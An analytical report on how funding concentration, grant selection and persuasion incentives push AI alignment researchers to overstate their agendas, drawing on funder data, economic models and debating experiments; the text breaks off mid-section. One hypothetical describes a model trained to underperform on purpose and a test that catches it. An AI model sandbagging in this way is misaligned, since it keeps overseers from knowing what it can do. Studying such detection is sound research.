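# How funding, hiring and publicity reward alignment researchers for overstating the importance of their agenda

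## Who pays for alignment research and how its importance is judged

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the British government, which pays for some of this work, describes it as steering advanced systems to act as intended, without unintentional or harmful behaviour. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and the misuse of AI by people. Alignment researchers compete for grants, jobs, donations and public attention, and nobody can yet measure how much a given line of research lowers the risk from AI. A researcher may therefore gain by claiming that safety depends on a particular method, whether or not the evidence supports the claim.

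### Agendas and employers

An agenda is a line of research with its own method and its own account of how it would make AI safer. Researchers call that account a theory of change: the chain of steps by which the work should reduce risk. Arb Research, in its third annual review of technical AI safety, wrote out such chains for dozens of agendas. Five of the better known are:

- Interpretability: researchers take a trained model apart and work out what each component computes, so that they can predict its behaviour in new situations or detect deception from the inside.
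- Evaluations: tests of whether a model has a given ability or tendency, so that companies and regulators know what precautions it needs.
- Scalable oversight: ways for people or weaker models to supervise stronger models, for instance by having two models debate before a judge.
- AI control: safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned and is trying to get round them.
- Agent foundations: the mathematics and philosophy of goals, agency and decision, in the hope of eventually designing systems that stay safe when they modify themselves.

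*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, at 67 organisations. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50, the evaluation group METR has 31, and university groups mostly have between 3 and 20. These figures are one person's guesses from team pages and published work. Readers objected that the lab figures looked too low, and the compiler agreed that they might be. The total also depends on what counts as safety work. Arb Research treats post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training, as an alignment agenda, and estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work in the labs' post-training teams.

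AI companies pay their own alignment researchers. Researchers at nonprofits and universities depend largely on donors and governments, and this money comes from a small number of funders.

### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (updated 1 November 2026) covers 13 funders, including Manifund's own donation platform. The largest is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

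| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Way in for applicants, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly its own search; some calls for proposals |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Its own search; occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own search; seldom answers proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | None |
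| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | General applications |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | General applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Occasional calls, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | General applications |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 | General applications |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | General applications |
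| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | General applications |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the $566 million listed for 2025, or 72%. Its expected share for 2026 is $1,000 million of $1,852 million, or 54%. The share falls because other funders are growing even faster, above all the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's 2026 figure of $250 million is one of the least certain in the table. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. If it gives only $130 million, Coefficient's share would be 58%.

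The totals are rough in other ways. Some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Two funders have no figure for 2025. The rows cover AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training courses, so alignment research gets only part of the sum. Manifund also describes Coefficient's billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics, but this caveat probably no longer applies. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts biosecurity separately. By the same definition it committed $351 million in 2025, which would put its share for that year at 69%.

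Counting donors instead of funds makes the field look even narrower. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn paid for the rest. Moskovitz supplied about $5 million of Lightcone's first round, to which Tallinn pledged $10 million. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth is heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash in AI companies would hit several of the funders in the table at once. The table doesn't include the UK's Alignment Project, which has £27 million for about 60 projects, pooled from governments, companies and foundations, a few of which are listed in the table separately.

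Six of the 13 funders take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Six others had neither a general application nor an open call in November. The remaining funder, Coefficient, has calls on set topics and a general application for training and community projects. One of its grants this year, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is more than the first six funders together expect to give.

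Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's AI policy team, explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) why the staff prefer to seek out founders. They identify a gap, headhunt a founder and help set up the project, because many of the gaps have drawn no good applications. They closed one call for proposals to make time for this. A headhunted founder doesn't have to persuade the funder that the work matters, as an applicant does, because the funder already thinks so. Any overstatement of the work's importance may then be the funder's own.

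### Why importance is hard to check

The importance of an agenda can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

importance = P(catastrophe without the agenda) − P(catastrophe with the agenda)

Nobody can observe either term. The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, and *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors, points out that harms which may appear only in the future limit useful feedback on which strategies work. The outcome may also happen only once. Medical researchers can compare thousands of treated patients with thousands of untreated ones, but nobody can compare our world with one where the same AI systems arrived and the agenda was never funded.

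A single outcome is also very weak evidence of whether an agenda worked. Suppose an evaluator (anyone who decides on a grant, a job or a training place) thinks an agenda is equally likely to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% or to have no effect. A one-point cut would be an enormous achievement. Yet if no catastrophe follows, the evaluator's confidence that the agenda worked should rise only from 50% to 50.3% under Bayes' rule.

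Credit for safety is hard to divide among safeguards. If either of two safeguards would stop a dangerous model, removing one changes nothing, so each looks worthless when judged separately, although losing both would be a disaster. If safety instead requires both, the researchers behind each can claim the whole benefit, and their claims add up to twice the actual benefit.

People can disagree for years about whether a grant helped or did harm. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, when OpenAI professed a strict focus on safety. OpenAI later became one of the companies driving the race for more capable models. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Nine years later, it is still a matter of opinion whether the world would be safer had the money gone elsewhere.

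Muehlhauser is more confident about feedback. He credits his colleagues with over a decade of learning from what their grants did or did not achieve, helped by private information about grantees. He has a point, since most agendas have earlier steps that someone can check. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) reports that real-world uses of interpretability had been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where it beat methods that never look inside the model. Such findings are informative about an agenda, though unwelcome to its advocates. But the same call warns that many techniques that may work on early powerful systems seem likely to fail on much more capable ones, because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart the people overseeing it. Good results on today's models are evidence about an agenda's early steps, while most of its claimed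 importance depends on the later ones.

### What evaluators use instead

Evaluators have no measure of how much risk a project reduces, so they rely on arguments, reputation and proxies. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Trevor Levin, who makes grants in AI policy, describes looking for whatever evidence would be most likely to change his mind. If a proposal seems weak but is outside his expertise, that might be a fifteen-minute call with the right expert. His colleague Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity, tested one proposal's assumptions, checked the applicants' record with colleagues and thought through the theory of change. These checks are sensible and would catch many incompetent or careless applicants, but they are better for assessing the people than for assessing whether the agenda matters. An expert's endorsement is also weak evidence if the expert lacks good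 grounds for it.

Funders also have little time to judge each proposal. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, put in well over the required hours and still wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable".

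Funders mostly report successes they can count. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a hacking benchmark that testers of frontier models now use, a grantee whose data newspapers and governments quote, a training programme that reports 80% of its alumni working in the field, and more than 4,500 people enrolled in courses. These results are useful to know, but none is itself a reduction in risk, and a field could achieve all of them while working on the wrong problems.

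Funding itself becomes a proxy for quality. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research group's announcement of the commitments, calls them "a strong vote of confidence" in its agenda. The commitments do show the funders' confidence, but if the funders relied on reputation and later evaluators treat the grant as a sign of quality, the same opinion counts twice.

Evaluators also lack a shared scale for judging importance. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, was trying to model AI grantmaking. In *Open Thread 456* he asked knowledgeable readers to put a numerical value on about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety. He then asked them to predict his own answers, so that he could tell real differences in worldview from random noise.

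### What counts as overstatement

Researchers overstate the importance of an agenda when they claim more for it than the evidence supports. This is different from exaggerating how dangerous AI is.

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a model to fail on purpose at certain tasks, builds a test to catch it, and catches 70 of 100 attempts. The team could report only that result. It could add that tests like this could warn companies and regulators that a model is hiding dangerous abilities. Or it could present the agenda as pivotal, meaning that AI would probably not turn out safe without it, because no one can regulate AI without such tests and unregulated AI will end badly. Real summaries come close to this last claim. Arb Research ends its theory of change for capability evaluations with "You can't regulate without them."

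The 70 catches are the same in every version, but each stronger version requires more other things to be true. To give a useful warning, the test must work on models that learned to hide their abilities unprompted. For the agenda to be pivotal, regulators must also act on the warning, their action must lower the risk, and no substitute, such as inspections or whistleblowers, can be good enough. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 24%, so a researcher who finds each one likely can still assert something that is probably false.

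A researcher's claim about the importance of their agenda might be true even if they are rewarded for making it, so overstatement is hard to identify in a single case. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, acknowledge "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about the future of AI, so a claim that looks inflated to one specialist can look about right to another. Comparing agendas helps a little. Several can be pivotal at once if safety needs all of them, but only one can be the most important. If the advocates of several agendas each claim that theirs is the most important, most of them are overstating.

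Overstatement can be dishonest or sincere. A researcher who calls the test pivotal while privately doubting it is lying. Another might write only true sentences but leave out that a much cheaper test caught 68 of the same 100 attempts, which is selective emphasis. A third fully believes the test is pivotal, on evidence that would justify only a tentative belief. All three give the evaluator too high an opinion of the agenda, but they are detected in different ways. Lies may show up as a difference between what people write in applications and what they tell friends, and the missing comparison will come out if someone else runs the cheaper test. Sincere overconfidence is harder to find, because the researcher gives the same answer in public, in private and in an anonymous survey. Competition can also make it more common without changing anyone's behaviour, by selecting the most overconfident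 applicants.

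## Why competition inflates claims even when researchers are honest

Competition can inflate the claims behind funded research even if every applicant is honest. An evaluator who picks the proposals that look most promising will tend to pick ones that the applicant or the evaluator has overestimated, and people who habitually claim more will win more often. Applicants may also exaggerate because everyone expects it, or come to believe their own pitch while preparing it.

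This numerical example gives the average project a value of 0 and measures all values in standard deviations, so a project worth 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The inputs are hypothetical because nobody has measured how much alignment projects vary in value. The example is useful for showing how the results change with the inputs.

### Picking the most promising proposals

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered an analyst who compares three options whose true values are all zero. The analyst's estimates are unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The bias comes entirely from picking the highest estimate.

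This disappointment shrinks if the options really differ, because a clearly better option can win on merit, but it shrinks slowly. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler calculated that it would fall to 0.54 with true values one standard deviation apart, replacing an earlier figure of 0.22 that came from a simulation error.

A grant round works the same way. Suppose the true values of the proposals follow a standard normal distribution, and each applicant honestly claims the true value plus an independent standard normal error. The funder accepts the tenth of proposals with the highest claims.

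- The variance of the claims is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41.
- The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the funded claims average 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48.
- Half the variance in claims comes from true values, so the true values of the funded projects average half as much, or 1.24.

Although nobody lied, the winners overstated the importance of their work by 1.24 on average, while the rejected applicants understated theirs by about 0.14. Anyone who reads only the funded proposals will get too favourable an impression of the field.

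The size of the gap depends on how noisy the claims are:

| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation between two independent estimates of the same project | Average funded claim | Average true value of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.92 | 0.78 |

Other sciences seem to be near the bottom of this table. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which reviewers of the same grant proposal showed little or no agreement. In other studies, a proposal's ranking was weakly related or unrelated to its later success, measured by publications and citations. Some of the agreement studies covered only accepted proposals, which probably makes agreement look worse than it is, and reviewers may be better at spotting flawed proposals than at ranking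 good ones. But alignment evaluators have a harder job in one respect, because they are trying to predict a reduction in risk that nobody can observe even afterwards.

Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four independent estimates halves the error, which would move a funder from the middle row of the table to the top one. But if all four experts share a mistaken assumption about how AI will develop, averaging won't remove the error it causes.

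Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, and to shrink noisy estimates more. If the average project is worth 0, the best guess is:

expected true value = claim × (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

In the grant round, this correction halves every claim. The funder is no longer disappointed, but the same applicants win. The correction changes the winners only if some claims are noisier than others. Suppose half the proposals come from an agenda whose claims are easy to test, with an error of 0.5, and half from a speculative agenda with an error of 2, and that the two are equally valuable on average. If the funder ranks the raw claims, the speculative agenda gets 86% of the grants and the funded projects are worth 0.86 on average. If the funder first shrinks each claim according to its error, the testable agenda gets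 86% and the average value rises to 1.28. So a funder who ranks unadjusted claims will favour the agendas whose importance is hardest to check.

The remedy requires a funder to know roughly how noisy each agenda's claims are, which is itself a matter of opinion. The remedy is also easy to overlook. The statistician Andrew Gelman published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) he reports that his earlier paper has drawn three citations in 20 years. He suspects that its dry title was part of the reason.

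Researchers are subject to the same curse when they choose what to work on. Suppose five agendas are equally valuable, and each researcher estimates the value of all five and joins the one they rate highest. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, they'll overrate their own agenda by 1.16 on average. Each agenda is then staffed by people who sincerely believe it is the best, and an evaluator who consults each agenda's experts will hear five inflated opinions. The effect is weaker if people choose an agenda for other reasons, such as their existing skills or the job on offer.

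### Picking the people who claim the most

Now suppose that half the applicants add 1 to every claim. Some may be lying, but others may be optimists or may have learned to write from people who write that way. Their projects are no better or worse than the others. If the funder again accepts the top tenth of claims, the inflaters take 78% of the grants, and each has a 15.7% chance of winning one, compared with 4.3% for a candid applicant.

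The average true value of the funded work falls only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.17, because the funder still chooses the better projects among the inflaters, and plenty of those are good. The funder's beliefs become much less accurate, since the average funded claim rises from 2.48 to 3.13 and the average overstatement from 1.24 to 1.96. A funder can therefore choose projects fairly well while everyone who reads the winning proposals gets a badly inflated idea of what they will achieve. The loss would be greater if less valuable projects were more likely to be inflated, or if the inflaters all worked on one agenda, which would then take most of the money.

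A funder who suspects inflation might subtract 0.5, the average amount, from every claim. This makes the funder's expectations more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same people win. If the funder has a fixed bar instead of a fixed number of grants, the discount hurts candid applicants. If the bar would admit 10% of applicants when everyone is candid, the discount lowers a candid applicant's chance of a grant from 10% to about 5%, while an inflater's chance is about 18%. To fix this, the funder needs to know who is inflating and discount only their claims.

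This is a selection effect, which means the pattern comes from who gets chosen and doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. It can build up over successive rounds. Suppose unsuccessful applicants leave the field, so that inflaters make up the same share of the next round's applicants as they did of the last round's winners. Inflaters would then win 94% of the next round's grants. Newcomers who copy the winners' habits could have a similar effect.

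Two rounds is probably too fast for a real field, since people who lose one competition often find a job or another grant. The inflation in the example is also large, at a full standard deviation of true value. But even a smaller difference in habits gives the people who claim more an advantage in every round.

### Inflation that everyone expects

Applicants who would rather be candid can still have good reason to inflate their claims. The standard model comes from Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a paper on the economics of careers. In it, employers judge managers' ability from their performance and set later wages accordingly, so managers take hidden actions that improve current results in order to seem more able. Economists call this signal jamming. Heinsalu (2018) fixed some errors in the mathematics in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* and found that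 the results remained qualitatively the same.

In a grant competition, the corresponding action is to inflate a claim. Suppose an applicant inflates by an amount h and receives:

net gain = sβh − h²/2c

Here s is the reward for each extra unit of value that the evaluator attributes to the project, and β is the weight the evaluator puts on the claim, so that adding h to the claim adds βh to the assessed value. The last term is the cost of inflating, in effort, conscience and risk of embarrassment. It rises steeply because a small exaggeration is easy to defend and a large one isn't. People with a higher c can inflate more cheaply. The net gain is highest at:

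h* = csβ

If c = 1, s = 2 and β = 0.5, which is the correct weight when half the variance in claims is error, every applicant inflates by 1. The evaluator knows this and subtracts 1 from each claim. The assessments are the same as if everyone had been candid, but inflating has left each applicant 0.5 worse off.

No applicant would gain by being the only one to stop inflating claims. The evaluator would still subtract 1 from the candid applicant's claim and so rate the project 0.5 lower than it deserves. That applicant would lose 1 in reward and save only 0.5 in cost. If all the applicants stopped together and the evaluator knew it, each would be better off by 0.5, but each would then be tempted to start again.

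It's unclear whether inflating a claim is dishonest when evaluators expect it. If every evaluator reads "pivotal" as "useful", an applicant who writes "pivotal" doesn't deceive them. But a journalist or new donor who doesn't know the convention will take the word literally.

The evaluator can subtract the right amount only because all applicants inflate equally. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do without an incentive, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise that action. The evaluator then cannot tell whether an applicant with a strong claim has a valuable project or just finds it easy to exaggerate. As the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

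A version of the grant example shows the size of the effect. Leave out honest error, and let c vary among applicants with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the value of their projects. The weight that claims deserve now depends on how much people inflate, which in turn depends on the weight. The two are consistent when:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + s²β²)

In this example β is also the share of the variation in claims that reflects true value. Claims become less informative as the reward grows, with this share falling from 68% at s = 1 to 50% at s = 2 and 34% at s = 4.

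More money for alignment gives applicants more to gain from inflating their claims if funders use it to make grants larger. If funders instead make more grants of the same size, the difference between a good application and a very good one may matter less.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that an evaluator can do better by committing in advance to give claims less weight than they will turn out to deserve. With s = 2, the best policy is to announce a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5. Applicants then inflate their claims about a sixth less, and the average squared error in the evaluator's assessments falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The gain is modest, and evaluators will be tempted to break the promise, because once applicants have responded to the lower weight, their claims are more informative and deserve a weight of 0.59. A funder with many competitors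 may also lose good projects to funders who give claims their full weight. Coefficient Giving, as the largest funder, is probably better placed than a small one to keep to this policy.

The muddling result assumes that the ability to game a measure is irrelevant to the quality being measured. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, in which similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes exam for entry to top universities. The higher stakes widened the gap between rich and poor students' scores, as one would expect if richer students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted students' college outcomes better. The ability to prepare, or whatever else the stakes brought out, was apparently relevant to doing well at university.

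Something similar could be true of proposals. Working out a persuasive theory of change takes thought, and a researcher who can explain clearly why an agenda matters may also be better at choosing experiments. If so, higher stakes could make applications more informative. But an applicant can also become more persuasive by leaving out a rival method or an unlikely step, which is no evidence that the project is good. Universities could compare exam scores with how students later performed, but funders have no similar way to check whether the most persuasive claims of importance were right.

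A better measure of importance might not reduce inflation. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) distinguishes evaluations that set a price from evaluations that allocate a fixed number of places by rank. A purer measure can backfire when evaluations set a price, because people have more reason to game a measure that evaluators trust. When the number of places is fixed, a purer measure never backfires in their model, and average gaming falls. By this reasoning, a training programme with 50 places is a safer setting for a new scoring system than a fund that makes larger grants for higher scores.

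### Coming to believe the pitch

People who try to persuade others may also persuade themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively, because real confidence is hard to fake. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) lists several laboratory studies of how the need to persuade affects belief.

In that study, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, all participants privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two. The experimenters paid more for accurate estimates, so anyone who exaggerated to them could expect to earn less.

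People who expected to persuade others put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% for the rest. Exactly half the participants could be in the top two, so both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of persuading someone added 4.2 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant if one participant, who answered 5%, is excluded. But the experimenters repeated the test with 400 more people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

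The experiment also tested whether being more confident led interviewers to rate a contestant more highly. Each contestant received a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so luck made some more confident than others who had done just as well. In the interviews they could say only one sentence, which stated their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate by about 0.32 points. The stated number and the contestant's manner seemed to contribute about equally. It is unclear whether better interviewers would be less swayed by confidence. The experimenters gave some interviewers a three-minute tutorial in spotting lies, but a fault in the randomisation made those results hard to interpret.

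Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. Their task involved persuading people in writing, which resembles a grant application more than a speed-dating interview does. The effect was 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the Munich experiments.

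Both of these studies concern people's opinions of their own ability. An alignment researcher mostly has to argue for a position, and the debating experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues ran are a closer match. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, on 19 motions about subjects such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies. The organisers assigned each debater to a side at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked three kinds of question:

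- How likely are certain factual statements to be true? Each statement would help one side if true. The two sides' answers differed by 7.2 percentage points, in the direction that suited each.
- How likely is the proposing side to win most of the parallel debates on the same motion? The gap was 5.9 points. The question left out the debater's own debate, so it measured confidence in the position and not in the speaker.
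- How would you divide money between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side of the motion? The difference was small and not statistically significant.

The debaters had not chosen their sides, so being told which side to argue and preparing the case must have caused the gaps. This seems to be partly because they thought of more arguments for their own side and failed to allow for this when they judged the question. An hour of debate did not close the gaps, although the debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards. On the factual questions, about 80% of the gap remaining after the debate was still there the next day.

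More experienced debaters showed about half the usual bias on factual questions but were no less biased about which side had the better case. The bias in factual beliefs was no smaller when the prize for accuracy was €50 instead of €5. The bias in confidence was smaller with the larger prize, but not by a statistically significant amount.

These effects are modest, about a fifth the size of the average effect in the laboratory studies. They matter more for claims that depend on a chain of steps. In the earlier example, four conditions that each had a 70% chance of holding had a 24% chance of all holding. If preparing the case raises a researcher's estimate of each by 3.6 points, half the gap between the two sides on factual questions, the estimate for all four rises to 29%. That is about a fifth higher, because the four small errors are all in the same direction.

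Nobody has run this experiment on alignment researchers, and the comparison with debaters could mislead in either direction. Researchers may defend an agenda to colleagues and funders for years, whereas the debaters had fifteen minutes. They also choose their agendas, so some of their confidence predates any need to persuade. On the other hand, researchers have to make their methods work, and a failed experiment is harder to dispute than an opponent's argument.

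### When evaluators know the applicants

Alignment is a small field, so evaluators often know the applicants and see more than one claim from each, and exaggerating can have later consequences. The grant examples leave this out. Coefficient Giving also headhunts some founders, who have no claim to inflate, though the optimizer's curse still applies to the funder's own estimates.

An evaluator who knows which applicants add 1 to their claims can subtract 1 from only those applicants' claims. In the example with equal numbers of inflaters and candid applicants, this correction restores the average value of the funded projects to 1.24 and gives both groups the same chance of a grant.

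A track record also makes inflation less rewarding. If the evaluator already has n independent assessments of the value of a researcher's work, each as informative as the new claim, the new claim deserves a weight of only 1/(n + 2). With c = 1 and s = 2, as before, a newcomer inflates by 1, a researcher with three earlier assessments by 0.4, and one with eight by 0.2. By this logic, newcomers and established researchers proposing something unlike their earlier work have the strongest reason to exaggerate. This holds only if the assessments are about the importance of the work, not just the researcher's competence.

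Evaluators who expect to meet an applicant again can punish exaggeration. If they detect inflation with probability p and then impose a penalty F for each unit of it, the best amount to inflate becomes:

h* = c(sβ − pF), or zero if this is negative

In the example sβ = 1, so inflation stops once pF reaches 1. If evaluators catch half of all exaggerations, a penalty of 2 per unit, the same size as the reward, is enough. If they catch one in twenty, the penalty must be 20. The early steps of a theory of change are much easier to check than the later ones, so punishment should make researchers careful about the early steps while leaving them free to exaggerate the rest.

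Punishing exaggeration works less well on people who believe their own claims, because they don't expect a penalty. The debaters' response to larger prizes suggests that higher stakes alone would not make them much more accurate. Punishment may also fall on the wrong people. Even in a fully honest competition, the funded projects fall short of their claims by 1.24 on average, so an evaluator who took every shortfall as evidence of exaggeration would punish honest researchers because they were selected.

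## What grant applications ask for and what persuasive wording earns

Alignment researchers often have only a few hundred words in a grant application to show that their work matters. When Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research in 2025, it asked applicants to begin with 300 words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Alignment Project's first round that year and allowed applicants 500 words for the problem, its importance and their proposed solution (AISI, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*).

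AISI received more than 800 applications and rejected about seven in eight on the short form. It shortlisted 101 and funded about 60. Reviewers also saw a plan, a budget and up to five earlier pieces of work, so they weren't judging claims of importance alone.

### What funders ask about importance and doubt

The table below compares five recent calls, including the Open Philanthropy call and the Alignment Project. The other three are Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which included some technical work; Project Tailwind (described in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*), which is for founders of new organisations; and BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, which support people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity.

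| Call | Importance | Doubts and possible failure | Rival approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research (closed April 2025) | May ask how the work relates to the funder's own worries about AI | Discusses its main concerns with applicants for larger grants | No question |
| AISI, Alignment Project (closed September 2025) | Why the problem is important and how the work is novel | Risks to the project and ways to reduce them | No question |
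| Coefficient Giving, AI governance (closed January 2026) | A plausible theory of change | Likely failures and possible harms, mostly in the full application | No question |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind (open) | A "compelling theory of change" | No question | Advises founders to talk to people already working on the problem |
| BlueDot, career transitions (open) | How the work could reduce catastrophic risk | Important uncertainties, tests and decision points | No question |

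AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so its application form shows how funders have chosen applications in the past, not what applicants face now.

All these funders want to know why the work matters, but none asks applicants in its published guidance to compare their approach with a rival or to estimate the chance that it will work. The researcher in the hypothetical case could answer all of AISI's first-stage questions truthfully without mentioning that a much cheaper test did almost as well. AISI wants proposals to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", but a method can be new without being better than the old one. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that applicants must pass all five criteria, including innovation. Someone who wanted to compare existing methods would therefore have a reason to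 make the project sound more original than it was.

AISI's researchers spent about three weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve their proposal, and AISI kept these researchers off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This was a sensible precaution, since the debaters in the earlier experiments became more confident in a position after only fifteen minutes of preparing to defend it.

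Coefficient asked more probing questions in its call for governance proposals. Applicants had to identify the main ways their project could fail or do harm, and show they could tell serious risks from minor ones. But staff first focused on the theory of change and the applicant's record and strategic judgment, and left most questions about risk for the full application. Because they count openness about one's reasoning as part of good judgment, candour could help from the start. Even so, an applicant who left out the project's main weakness could reach the full application stage with a more straightforward case.

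Coefficient Giving sends mixed signals to founders who apply to Project Tailwind. It warns them that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions and that success will be nearly impossible to measure. It also offers $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, which a founder with serious doubts could accept in good conscience. Yet it expects the very best founders to have "strong opinions on the best approach", and *Project Tailwind* says of Coefficient's cause that "this may be the most important problem of our time". Applicants who use similar language may be flattering the funder or may simply agree with it.

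Before anyone applied, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and set a high bar for three others, including new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of objective importance. A researcher with a new approach to superintelligence had to overcome the funder's doubts, and so had more to gain from a bold claim than one in a starred area, who had little need to argue that the area mattered. Researchers could also gain by describing their existing work as if it belonged to a starred area.

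BlueDot puts less weight on the agenda and expects plans to change. Its staff look for people who can identify important uncertainties and notice when an approach is failing. Because these grants are bets on a person, applicants don't need to claim that their agenda is pivotal. BlueDot also makes smaller grants of up to $20,000. Its *Rapid Grants* take about 15 minutes to apply for, and the 1,362 awarded so far average about $3,200, so applicants have little to gain from arguing at length that their work is important.

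Funders who tolerate failure may encourage applicants to exaggerate the benefits of success rather than its likelihood. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it told donors that "most grants will return little or nothing" and that occasional big successes would make up for the rest. An applicant to such a fund can safely admit that a project will probably fail, but then has to show that success would bring enormous benefits, which nobody can check. A researcher who honestly gives a project a 5% chance of success can still double its apparent value by doubling the imagined benefit.

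Some funders explicitly ask for candour. Tom Barnes, answering questions about the EA Infrastructure Fund, another of EA Funds' programmes, recommended "honestly communicating the strengths and weaknesses of your project" instead of trying to sell it. In the same answer, he gave an unclear theory of change as his first example of a mistake. These two pieces of advice can conflict, since an honest account of how a project would reduce AI risk may well be unclear because nobody knows how the later steps will go.

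### Whether promotional wording wins grants

Large studies of wording and funding come from biomedicine. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked for promotional words, such as "revolutionary" or "critical", that a neutral synonym could replace without loss of information. Two of them read examples in context of the 1,888 adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly between the first and last years, and counted an adjective as promotional if more than 30% of its uses were. They found 139 promotional adjectives, of which 130 had become more common and nine less common.

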